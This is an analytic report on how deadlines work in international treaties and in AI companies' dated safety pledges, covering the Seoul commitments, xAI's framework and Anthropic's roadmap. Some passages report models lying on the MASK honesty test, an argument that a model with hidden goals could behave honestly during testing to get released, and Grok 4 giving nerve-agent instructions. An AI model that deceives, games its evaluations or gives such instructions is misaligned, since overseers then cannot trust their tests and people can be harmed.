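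Helfer points out, though, that if leaving a treaty is too easy, governments will leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners will hesitate to invest in an arrangement that may not last. Governments may not join a treaty that is too hard to leave, or may break its rules when compliance becomes more burdensome. Choosing how easy to make withdrawal would be especially hard for an international agreement on AI, which some campaigners want by a fixed date, because few people would claim to know what AI models will be able to do in five years.

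Koremenos's figures cover only the text of the clauses, not whether members let agreements lapse, renewed them or ignored the date. Helfer notes that scholars have studied the design of such clauses much more than their use. The evidence on use comes from individual treaties.

### Two nuclear treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, and the other members promised never to acquire any. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to be permanent. Italy and West Germany, among others, were reluctant to give up the option of nuclear weapons forever without knowing how the bargain would turn out. *The Continent of International Law* notes that governments were still negotiating the duration clause six years after the talks began.

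Negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty settled on a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The text did not say what would happen if the conference reached no decision. Lawyers disagreed about it, and few governments wanted to find out. In May 1995 the members made the treaty permanent without a vote, after more than 100 of them had sponsored a resolution to do so.

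In return, countries without nuclear weapons got the conference to adopt a set of goals, one of which was to finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by the end of 1996. The test ban opened for signature that September, but negotiators met the deadline by writing a treaty with an event trigger and no long-stop date. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and several still haven't, including the United States and China.

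When members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent in 1995, they also gave up the threat of letting it end. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) criticizes the nuclear powers for making no progress on disarmament for more than 15 years. The 1995 decision can't be the whole reason, because the United States and Russia signed a substantial arms treaty in 2010.

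That treaty, New START, took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It ran for ten years, and the two governments could extend it by up to five more. In his last months in office in 2020, President Trump offered a short extension on conditions that Russia rejected. President Biden agreed to the full five years about two weeks after his inauguration, just before the treaty would have expired.

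Relations then collapsed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine. Both sides stopped exchanging data. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the State Department still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Both countries had planned their forces around the treaty, so staying close to its limits required little change.

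The two governments had used up the extension by the second expiry date, in February 2026. President Putin proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to the limits informally for another year, without inspections. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that Trump called this a good idea but had sent no formal reply when the treaty expired. American officials wanted a new agreement that would also cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons, but China refused to take part.

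A week after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. An American official said the United States could deploy warheads from its reserve if the president ordered it. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that the two countries' deployed arsenals could nearly double if both loaded every missile and bomber to the maximum, which it thought highly unlikely. Bombers could take on weapons within days or weeks, while refitting submarines would take many months.

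No negotiations had begun by December 2026. In November, Trump, Putin and China's President Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They described no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

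The expiry date did part of what Koremenos's theory predicts. It allowed the United States to stop being bound when China's build-up changed American calculations, and that prospect may have made the treaty easier to accept in 2010. But the coffee producers renegotiated because they all still wanted quotas. An expiry date gives governments a chance to negotiate new terms, but they won't take it if one of them thinks it can do without the agreement or get a better one later.

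### Britain's departure from the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's founding treaty gives a departing country two years to agree the terms of its exit. If there is no agreement by then, its membership ends anyway. Extending the period requires the consent of the departing country and every remaining member. Britain gave notice on 29 March 2017, so it was due to leave on 29 March 2019.

The terms of this deadline were severe. Any one of 27 governments could refuse an extension, and the default, leaving without an agreement, would have put up customs barriers overnight. The British House of Commons nevertheless rejected the exit agreement three times between January and March 2019, although most members also opposed leaving without one. The other EU governments feared the disruption too, especially at the Irish border, and none of them wanted to be blamed for it.

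Britain and the EU moved the date of Britain's departure to 12 April 2019, then to 31 October, and then to 31 January 2020. Before the last extension, the new prime minister, Boris Johnson, said that he would rather be "dead in a ditch" than ask for one, but Parliament passed a law that forced him to ask. Britain left on 31 January, after an election had given Johnson a large majority for a revised agreement.

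This resembles the case of the regulator in the worked example, who would rather extend a deadline than impose a ban. Each of the 27 governments could refuse an extension on its own, but that right made little difference because none of them wanted to use it.

The next deadline held. The exit agreement kept most EU rules in force in Britain until 31 December 2020 while the two sides negotiated over trade. They could extend this period once, but only if they decided to before 1 July. Johnson's government passed a law forbidding ministers to agree to an extension, and the period was not extended. The negotiators reached a trade agreement on 24 December.

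The law was a fairly weak commitment device, since the majority that passed it could have repealed it. The closing of the extension window probably did more to make the deadline credible, because after June the two sides would have needed a new legal agreement to get more time. Johnson was also openly willing to accept the default this time, partly because it was milder than in 2019. The exit agreement had already settled the Irish border, the money Britain owed and the rights of EU citizens living in Britain.

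### Sanctions that returned without a vote

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. The other countries in the deal wanted to be able to bring the sanctions back if Iran cheated. Normally this would take a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

The negotiators let any country in the deal complain to the Council of a serious breach. Sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them off. A veto now helped a country that wanted to enforce the deal, because it could block that resolution. This power, known as snapback, would expire on 18 October 2025.

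The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to use snapback two years later, but most of the Council held that it no longer had the right. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. Britain, France and Germany put up with this for years, and then complained to the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to use snapback would lapse. They offered to delay the sanctions by up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but judged that Iran had not met these conditions.

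On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions off. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and again got four votes. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

The design worked as intended and is the closest thing in these treaties to a hammer provision. Snapback's approaching expiry also put pressure on the enforcers, who would lose the threat for good if they waited too long. An enforcer that can act at any time can keep giving the other side more time.

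But the penalty did not bring Iran back into compliance. Iran, Russia and China declared that the sanctions had no legal force, and Iran abandoned an inspection agreement it had reached earlier in September. An automatic default determines which rules apply on a given day, but governments still have to carry them out.

### Destroying weapons and clearing mines

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave members ten years to destroy their chemical weapons. It also set earlier targets for the most dangerous kinds: 1 per cent after three years, 20 per cent after five and 45 per cent after seven. Members could jointly grant a country more time, but not beyond 29 April 2012.

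The United States met the first two targets and needed an extension for the third, so other governments knew several years ahead that it would probably miss the 2007 deadline. In 2006 the members extended the deadlines for both the United States and Russia to the latest date the treaty allowed, in 2012. The United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stockpile by that date. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

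Nothing happened automatically when the two countries missed the 2012 date. The members could have restricted their rights under the treaty, but a penalty would not have destroyed the weapons sooner. The treaty did not allow the members to extend the deadline, so they decided in 2011, with only Iran voting against, that the late countries should finish as soon as they could, publish a planned completion date and report regularly on progress.

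Much of the American delay came from the work itself. People living near the storage sites in Colorado and Kentucky feared the smoke from incinerators, and Congress told the army to look for other methods. The army then had to design and build new plants. A stricter deadline might have made the army choose a faster and more dangerous method.

The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, sets two deadlines, only one of which can be extended. A country must destroy the mines in its stores within four years of joining. It must clear the mines in the ground within ten years, but the other members can vote to give it up to ten more each time it asks.

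More than 90 countries have destroyed their landmine stockpiles, most of them on time, though Belarus, Greece, Turkey and Ukraine missed the deadline. Clearance deadlines, however, have often been extended. The first fell in 2009, and in 2008 fifteen countries asked for more time. The members granted every request. Bosnia and Herzegovina received extensions of ten, two and six years, the last running to 2027. Zimbabwe had received five extensions by 2018. Britain received extensions of ten and five years to clear the Falkland Islands, and finished in 2020.

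The strict deadline for destroying stockpiled mines may have worked because the task was easier than clearing minefields, so its success doesn't show that ruling out extensions makes a deadline work. A government knows where its stockpiles are and can blow them up in a few months, while minefields may be unmapped or lie in mountains or war zones. The negotiators probably allowed extensions for clearance because they expected countries to need them. Refusing an extension would also have weakened a country's legal position without removing any mines.

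Extension requests have some use because they make delay visible. A country that wants more time has to explain what it has cleared, what remains and how it will pay for the rest, and other governments can question the plan before they vote. Requiring a company to publish its progress and its reasons before it moves a date would be similar. But the requests put little pressure on a government that can expect approval.

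Members can also leave the convention with six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, citing the threat from Russia, and Finland and Poland soon followed. By late February 2026 all five had left.

### Why the ozone dates held

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Its first timetable required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the middle of 1998. In 1990 the members replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1 January 1996. Unlike the other treaty dates here, these moved earlier. A two-thirds majority could tighten the timetable for all members without each country having to ratify the change.

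Most industrialised countries met the 1996 date, apart from small exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers. Poorer countries largely kept to a separate timetable, which ran from a freeze in 1999 to a phase-out in 2010. Global production and use of the controlled ozone-destroying chemicals have fallen by about 99 per cent.

Several things made compliance cheaper than delay, most importantly that companies had found substitutes. DuPont, then the biggest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it could sell the replacements. Firms that had invested in replacements wanted the deadlines kept because a postponement would have let rivals keep selling cheaper CFCs.

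Trade rules discouraged countries from staying out, because members could not buy the chemicals from non-members or sell to them. A fund paid for by richer countries has given poorer ones more than $4 billion to cover the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China and India joined only after members agreed to create the fund. The separate timetable for poorer countries meant they faced each deadline after the substitutes had become cheaper and better tested.

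Russia and several of its neighbours couldn't meet the 1996 deadline after the Soviet economy collapsed. The other members recorded the breach, agreed a new timetable and made international funding conditional on progress, and Russia closed its CFC plants at the end of 2000. There have been breaches since. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen again, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

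Parts of the Montreal Protocol could carry over to AI. An agreement could restrict trade in AI chips with countries outside it, give poorer countries money and more time, and let a majority bring dates forward. But a refrigerator maker could replace CFCs and keep selling refrigerators, whereas a company told not to train a more capable model has nothing equivalent to sell instead. Deadlines for safety testing or security seem closer to the ozone case, because a company can meet them and stay in business.

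### The dates compared

| Treaty and date | Default | Who could extend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1995 | Unclear | A majority of members | Made permanent |
| New START, February 2021 | Limits end | The two governments | Extended by five years |
| New START, February 2026 | Limits end | Nobody under the treaty; the two governments informally | Expired with no successor |
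| Article 50, 29 March 2019 | Exit without an agreement | Britain and all 27 other members | Moved three times |
| Brexit transition, 31 December 2020 | Trade barriers | Both sides, before 1 July 2020 | Date held; agreement a week before |
| Iran sanctions, 27 September 2025 | Sanctions return | The Security Council, subject to veto | Sanctions returned; Iran did not comply |
| Chemical weapons, 2007 | Duty continues | Members, to 2012 at the latest | Moved to 2012; Russia finished in 2017, the US in 2023 |
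| Ottawa Convention, mine clearance after ten years | Duty continues | A majority of members, repeatedly | Many dates moved; all 15 requests in 2008 granted |
| Ottawa Convention, stores after four years | Duty continues | Nobody | Mostly met |
| Montreal Protocol, CFCs, 1996 and 2010 | Duty continues, with possible loss of funds or rights | Members | Largely met; earlier dates brought forward |

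Dates moved when everyone who could grant more time preferred to do so. This mattered more than how harsh the consequences of missing the date were. Leaving the EU without an agreement was among the harshest, yet governments postponed the exit date three times, while the ozone dates held with mild penalties. Meeting the completion dates depended mostly on whether the work was feasible and worth doing.

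### Easy promises

Ten cases from eight famous agreements can't establish what makes treaty deadlines work. Even a much larger sample could mislead, because governments choose which promises to make and most readily promise what they already mean to do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that high rates of compliance may therefore show only that treaties require little and so don't need strong enforcement.

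Some of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals would have happened without any treaty. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and by the early 1990s its manufacturers were ready to switch from CFCs. The treaty probably made more difference in countries that joined because of the fund and the trade rules, but nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise.

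Permanent treaties can also be easy promises. Koremenos suggests that the United States is sometimes willing to ratify a treaty with no end date because the text is too vague to require much change. She argues that the short coffee agreements, under which the United States set aside its free-market principles, were a deeper commitment than the permanent convention against racial discrimination. When a government or company accepts a date without much argument, it is worth checking how much of the work was already done.

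Selection can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Negotiators may write strong defaults such as snapback mainly for partners they distrust, who are more likely to break the agreement, so a simple count could make strong defaults look harmful. A better test would compare similar tasks, given to similar countries under different extension rules. The two Ottawa deadlines come close, but destroying stockpiles and clearing minefields are too different.

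A country can be willing to meet a deadline and still miss it, as the United States did with its chemical weapons. In 1985, twelve years before the chemical weapons treaty took effect, Congress ordered the army to destroy its existing stockpile by September 1994. The treaty therefore committed the United States to something its own law already required, but the country finished almost 29 years after that first deadline.

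## Dated safety pledges by AI companies

The best-known dated pledge in AI is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more signed later. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. Three of the original sixteen had already published such a framework, so the promise was easy for them. The others had almost nine months before the summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

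The commitments were fairly specific about what a framework should contain. Each company had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. But the commitments named nobody to check the frameworks and set no penalty for a company that had none, so the only automatic consequence was the embarrassment of arriving at the Paris summit without one.

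### Who published

The table gives the date of each company's first framework and the outcome by the Paris deadline. The third column shows how many of nine common elements, such as danger thresholds and testing plans, METR found in each document in March 2025. An asterisk marks a company that signed after Seoul.

| Company | First document | METR's elements, out of 9 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
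| Anthropic | September 2023 | 9 | Met on time |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 9 | Met on time |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, days before the pledge | 9 | Met on time |
| Magic* | July 2024 | 7 | Met on time |
| Naver | 2024 | 5 | Met on time |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 8 | Met on time |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | 9 | Met on time |
| Cohere | 7 February 2025 | 3 | Met in form but not in substance |
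| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 9 | Met on time |
| Amazon | 10 February 2025 | 8 | Met on time |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft); 20 August 2025 (full version) | 5 (draft) | Met late |
| Nvidia* | By March 2025 | 3 | Met in form but not in substance |
| IBM | By March 2025 | Not compared | Met in form but not in substance |
| Samsung | By March 2025 | Not compared | Met in form but not in substance |
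| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None found | – | Still pending, overdue |
| 01.AI*, MiniMax* | None found | – | Still pending, overdue |

The cases marked "in form" are judgments. According to METR, IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on its devices. In March 2025, METR found no capability threshold or condition for stopping work in Cohere's or Nvidia's document. Cohere could reply that the Seoul text allows thresholds that aren't based on capability. Nvidia is a borderline case because METR reported in its December 2025 comparison that Nvidia had a condition for halting development.

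The number of companies that failed to meet the pledge depends on the standard used. Four of the original sixteen companies published nothing. Counting IBM and Samsung as failures too brings the total to six, and including xAI and Cohere brings it to eight. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, counted ten shortly after the summit because it asked whether each company had publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Meta failed that test, although it had published a fairly full document a week before the deadline.

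None of the companies without a framework appears to have formally withdrawn. When Inflection signed, its co-founder Reid Hoffman said in a UK government press release that the company looked forward to discussing its framework in France. By then Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft and was turning away from building the most advanced models, which may explain why no framework followed. The companies without a framework also include all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. Two of them, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed later and so had less time before the Paris summit. The UK government updated its list of signatories only on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit.

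### Whether the summit caused the rush

In September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found only four companies with a framework. Six companies, counting xAI with its draft, published one between 3 and 10 February 2025. Google DeepMind, which already had a framework, released a new version the same week.

Eight companies published their first framework in the 265 days between the pledge and the summit, six of them in the last eight days. At an even pace, companies would have published about a quarter of one framework in those eight days, so the timing is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The students in Bisin and Hyndman's experiment also finished their word lists just before each deadline.

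It is harder to know whether these companies would have published without the summit. One piece of evidence is that few companies published after it. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December 2025. If companies had been publishing because their models were becoming more dangerous, or because they expected new laws, some of the remaining companies should have published during those nine months.

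The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not sign the pledge, and neither had published a framework by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Every company on METR's list did sign. But companies choose what to sign, and those that already planned to write a framework had the least reason to refuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote theirs without any shared date, so the pledge can't have caused those three frameworks.

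The summit almost certainly determined when the other companies published. It probably also led some of them to write a document they would otherwise have put off, perhaps indefinitely, though it's impossible to tell from the evidence which ones. Microsoft and Amazon had safety staff and legal departments that were already following European rules, and might have published within a year anyway.

### How much the documents differed

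The frameworks that companies published in the final week varied in how much they covered. Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, included all nine of METR's elements, while Cohere included three. METR originally drew up its list from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those three were bound to do well on it. The list also records only whether an element is present, so a company can get credit for a threshold that is too vague to apply.

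Only six of the twelve documents combined capability thresholds with conditions for halting both deployment and development. These were the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Some of the six companies also made their commitments conditional. Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

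Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere the lowest score of the same twelve companies, 8 per cent. They calculated that a company that copied its rivals' best existing practice on every point would score 54 per cent, three times the median. A lack of knowledge about how to write a better framework therefore does not fully explain the weak ones. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, which is close to the core of what they promised in Seoul.

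The Seoul deadline was for publication, so a company could meet it without settling these harder questions. The pledge also allowed companies to change their approach as the science developed, provided they publicly explained why. A company can reasonably keep such a promise by publishing a short first version and improving it later, but the improvement then has no deadline.

### xAI's missed date

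On 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit, Elon Musk's company xAI (2025) released an eight-page draft of its risk management framework. It said it planned to release an updated version within three months. The draft covered only "future models not currently in development", so it did not apply to any version of xAI's chatbot Grok that people could already use or that the company was building.

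That made the new date 10 May. xAI published no update by then. The Midas Project noticed, and the technology press reported it within days. Several reports, including *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025), said that xAI had released the draft "at the AI Seoul Summit in February", but the Seoul summit took place nine months before the draft appeared. The mistake makes 10 May look like xAI's first deadline. xAI had already promised a framework by the Paris summit, and it gave itself a three-month extension on the day that promise fell due.

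xAI also worded its pledge as a forecast, saying it "planned" to publish, and attached no consequence to being late. In July it released Grok 4, a much stronger model, without a finished framework. The full version came out on 20 August, 102 days after the date in the draft and 191 days after the start of the summit. By then xAI had agreed to follow the safety chapter of a European code of practice, which requires a framework. That agreement may have done more than the missed date to get the framework published.

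In the August version, xAI set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model would have to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on a test called MASK. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In one example, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

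AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* made the most detailed criticism. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site, argued that a model's willingness to lie about mammoths when told to sell zoo tickets is little evidence of whether it would secretly pursue its own goals, and that a model with such goals might behave honestly during a test to get released. He thought a limit of 50 per cent would be far too high even if the test measured the right thing. He also doubted xAI's statement that its security could keep out a determined criminal group, because Musk said a week later that an engineer had taken the company's entire code. The August version dropped the February draft's example limits on dangerous capabilities. When Stein-Perlman wrote, xAI had not replied to him.

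About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied in 71.9 per cent of cases on the MASK test. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (The Midas Project, 2026), Gallagher writes that xAI justified this by saying the framework's limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with coding models because they act with less supervision. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied in 49 per cent of cases, just under the limit.

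xAI eventually delivered the document it had promised, with two limits that outsiders could check. At the first check, xAI was over one of them. The company has since replaced the document, most recently on 30 June (xAI, 2026).

### Promises that take years

A company can write a framework in a few months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also set dates for work that takes longer and that outsiders can't easily see.

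In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and gave it four years. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team's leaders, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups, and it signed the Seoul commitments a few days after the resignations.

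The promise of computing power was weaker than it sounded. OpenAI pledged a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, but did not say how much it would provide each year. AI companies' computing power grows very quickly. If OpenAI's doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be little more than 1 per cent of the total four years later. OpenAI also published no figures for checking its progress, and the public learned about the shortage only because former insiders talked.

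OpenAI never set a new date for either promise. The computing pledge is best classed as withdrawn, since the team that was supposed to receive the computing power no longer exists. The four-year goal is formally still pending until July 2027, although OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for it after ten months. Yearly targets for computing power would have revealed the problem sooner, or at least forced the company to explain it.

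When Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, it set a nearer target, aiming to implement the framework fully by early 2025. In February 2025 it reported that it had built the framework into its procedures for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. If that report is accurate, the company met its target on time.

Outsiders have had trouble confirming this. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute said it was unclear how much of the framework had been implemented, and in July 2026 it listed implementation as still in progress. These findings don't contradict the company's report, because Google DeepMind had by then adopted newer and broader versions of the framework. But if the framework keeps changing, "fully implemented" has no end point.

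In March 2025 Google publicly released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it didn't publish a safety document for the model until about three weeks later. That August, sixty British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The commitments include transparency but set no deadline for providing it after a release, so each side could defend its reading.

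### Pledges with no date

In July 2023, ten months before Seoul, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, none with a deadline. They covered matters such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they would start immediately and continue until laws covered the same subjects.

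In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point on a question if it had itself published sufficient evidence by the end of 2024. The 16 companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. On protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

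A company that kept its promise can still get a zero if it did not disclose its work, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences against theft. Some of the commitments were also a poor fit for some signatories. Several companies mostly use models built by others, so they have few weights of their own to protect.

The White House score of 53 per cent is not directly comparable with the Seoul record, so any difference between them can't simply be credited to the Seoul deadline. The Seoul pledge can be judged by whether a company published one document, while the White House score covers 30 practices, many of them ongoing. The companies also differ, since only nine of the sixteen original Seoul signatories were in the White House group.

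Differences between the companies may also explain which of them met the Seoul deadline. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made both pledges. They had the six highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study of the undated pledge, each at least 60 per cent, and all of them met the Seoul date. Cohere, IBM, Inflection and, later, Nvidia also made both pledges, but they scored lower on the undated one, and none of them clearly met the dated one in substance. The same companies did well with and without a date, which suggests that their size, their safety staff and the attention they attract made the difference. A date may still have helped, but measuring its effect would require similar companies to make the same promise, some with a deadline and some without.

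Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they have done about each part. A missing report would be much easier to notice than a missing security measure, though the reporting deadline would not force anyone to do the work.

### What watchdogs can do

Governments announced the Seoul pledge, but small non-profit groups have done most of the public checking. METR keeps a list of frameworks, The Midas Project grades the signatories and records changes to their policies, and AI Lab Watch has examined individual documents. Together they have made it very likely that broken promises will be noticed, at least when the promise was to publish something. The press overlooked nearly all the failed emissions targets in Jiang and colleagues' sample, but The Midas Project graded the Seoul signatories within days of the deadline, and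 the press reported xAI's second missed date within four days.

The penalty for missing a deadline has been small, however. xAI published its framework more than three months after the bad press. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, almost 16 months after the Paris summit. Watchdogs have made it almost certain that a missed deadline will be noticed, but they have been able to do little to increase the penalty.

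They have had some smaller effects. Stein-Perlman reported that Grok 4 still gave instructions for making a nerve agent a week after xAI described its safeguards. It had stopped by the time he wrote, but he could not tell why. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index answered its survey in 2026. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said there had been almost no interest at first, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Participation can also fall. In late 2025 the institute recorded xAI's framework as substantially implemented, but xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, and the institute then described implementation as in progress.

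Now that most large developers have a framework, disputes have shifted from dates to the events that trigger a commitment. Google's framework calls for new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 Google released an updated reasoning mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new risk tests, a spokesperson said that the earlier model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further tests before release. That month OpenAI released a coding model that it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said the rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently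 for long periods. Nobody outside either company had the authority to decide before release whether the commitments had been triggered.

The watchdogs have their own positions on AI risk. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on it and that several members of the institute's grading panel share its concerns. The institute's 2026 grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for Mistral and DeepSeek. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Mistral told Axios that the institute's index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models, and that those customers can add the safety controls they need. The reply that Axios printed contains no new date for the framework that Mistral had promised to publish by February 2025.

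## Anthropic's dated safety goals and how each turned out

The Seoul pledge set a single date for many companies. Anthropic keeps a public archive of its own dated safety goals, so readers can track its record across several deadlines. It set the first of these goals in February 2026. By late November it had closed seven, and five were still pending.

### Three days late in 2024

Anthropic had already missed one of its own safety deadlines. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it published in September 2023, set a three-month interval for testing its models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes to the policy that it finished one round of tests in 2024 three days late. That October, it published a new version that extended the interval to six months.

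Anthropic said the extra days had improved the tests because its staff had more time to draw out what the models could do. It also said that a longer interval would avoid rushed work and that the old policy had defined the interval ambiguously.

Anthropic disclosed three other shortfalls. It had replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, though the policy arguably required an update. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one subject, Anthropic hadn't designed the tests to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. It judged that none of these shortfalls had created more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance.

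Few people would object to a delay of three days, and outsiders know about it only because Anthropic reported it. Doubling the interval from three months to six was a bigger change. It may have been right, since a tight deadline can cut safety checks short, as it may have done at the FDA. But Anthropic could have kept the three-month interval and added a one-week grace period.

Anthropic also cited the October 2024 revision to explain why it had not kept a promise tied to an event rather than a date. In 2023 it had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. It applied third-level safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 but had not publicly defined the fourth level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes a spokesperson who called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the revision, which had changed how the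 levels worked.

### Public goals that do not bind

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, removing its promise to pause and adding a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making models behave as intended) and public policy. Anthropic describes them there as "not hard commitments" but goals on which it will openly grade itself. It can change them, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it.

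Anthropic wants the list to work as a forcing function. Anthropic (2026) explains in the roadmap that many of the goals need people from different departments who answer to different managers, and that a public goal should help them coordinate.

The only automatic consequence of missing a date is disclosure. Anthropic has to list missed goals and changes to the roadmap in its Risk Reports, a requirement it kept in the July 2026 version of the policy. These reports assess the dangers of its models, and Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months. It published the first in February and the second on 14 August, just inside the six-month limit.

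### The seven closed goals

The results and dates below come from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company's archive.

| Goal | Original target | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April | Met on time, or at most a day late |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March | Met on time |
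| Complete the first phase of a high-security prototype | 15 May 2026 | Moved on 5 May to 30 September; then "broadly" achieved, without physical controls | Moved before it fell due |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Document dated June; counted as fulfilling the goal by 8 July | Met on time |
| Build a prototype for verifying model outputs | 30 September 2026 | Finished 30 September | Met on time |
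| Oversee training against the company's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly unmet; retired 19 October | Withdrawn after it fell due |
| Automate the search for ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 | Met on time |

The first two goals were easy, and Anthropic had said it was highly confident of meeting both. One required it to choose some projects, begin them and set further goals for each. The other required a report, which outsiders have not seen. Anthropic had also promised that within six weeks of finishing the report it would either publish a new goal on data retention or announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not publish one. It said that it had a major project on the subject under way and that other internal processes would put enough pressure on the work without a public date.

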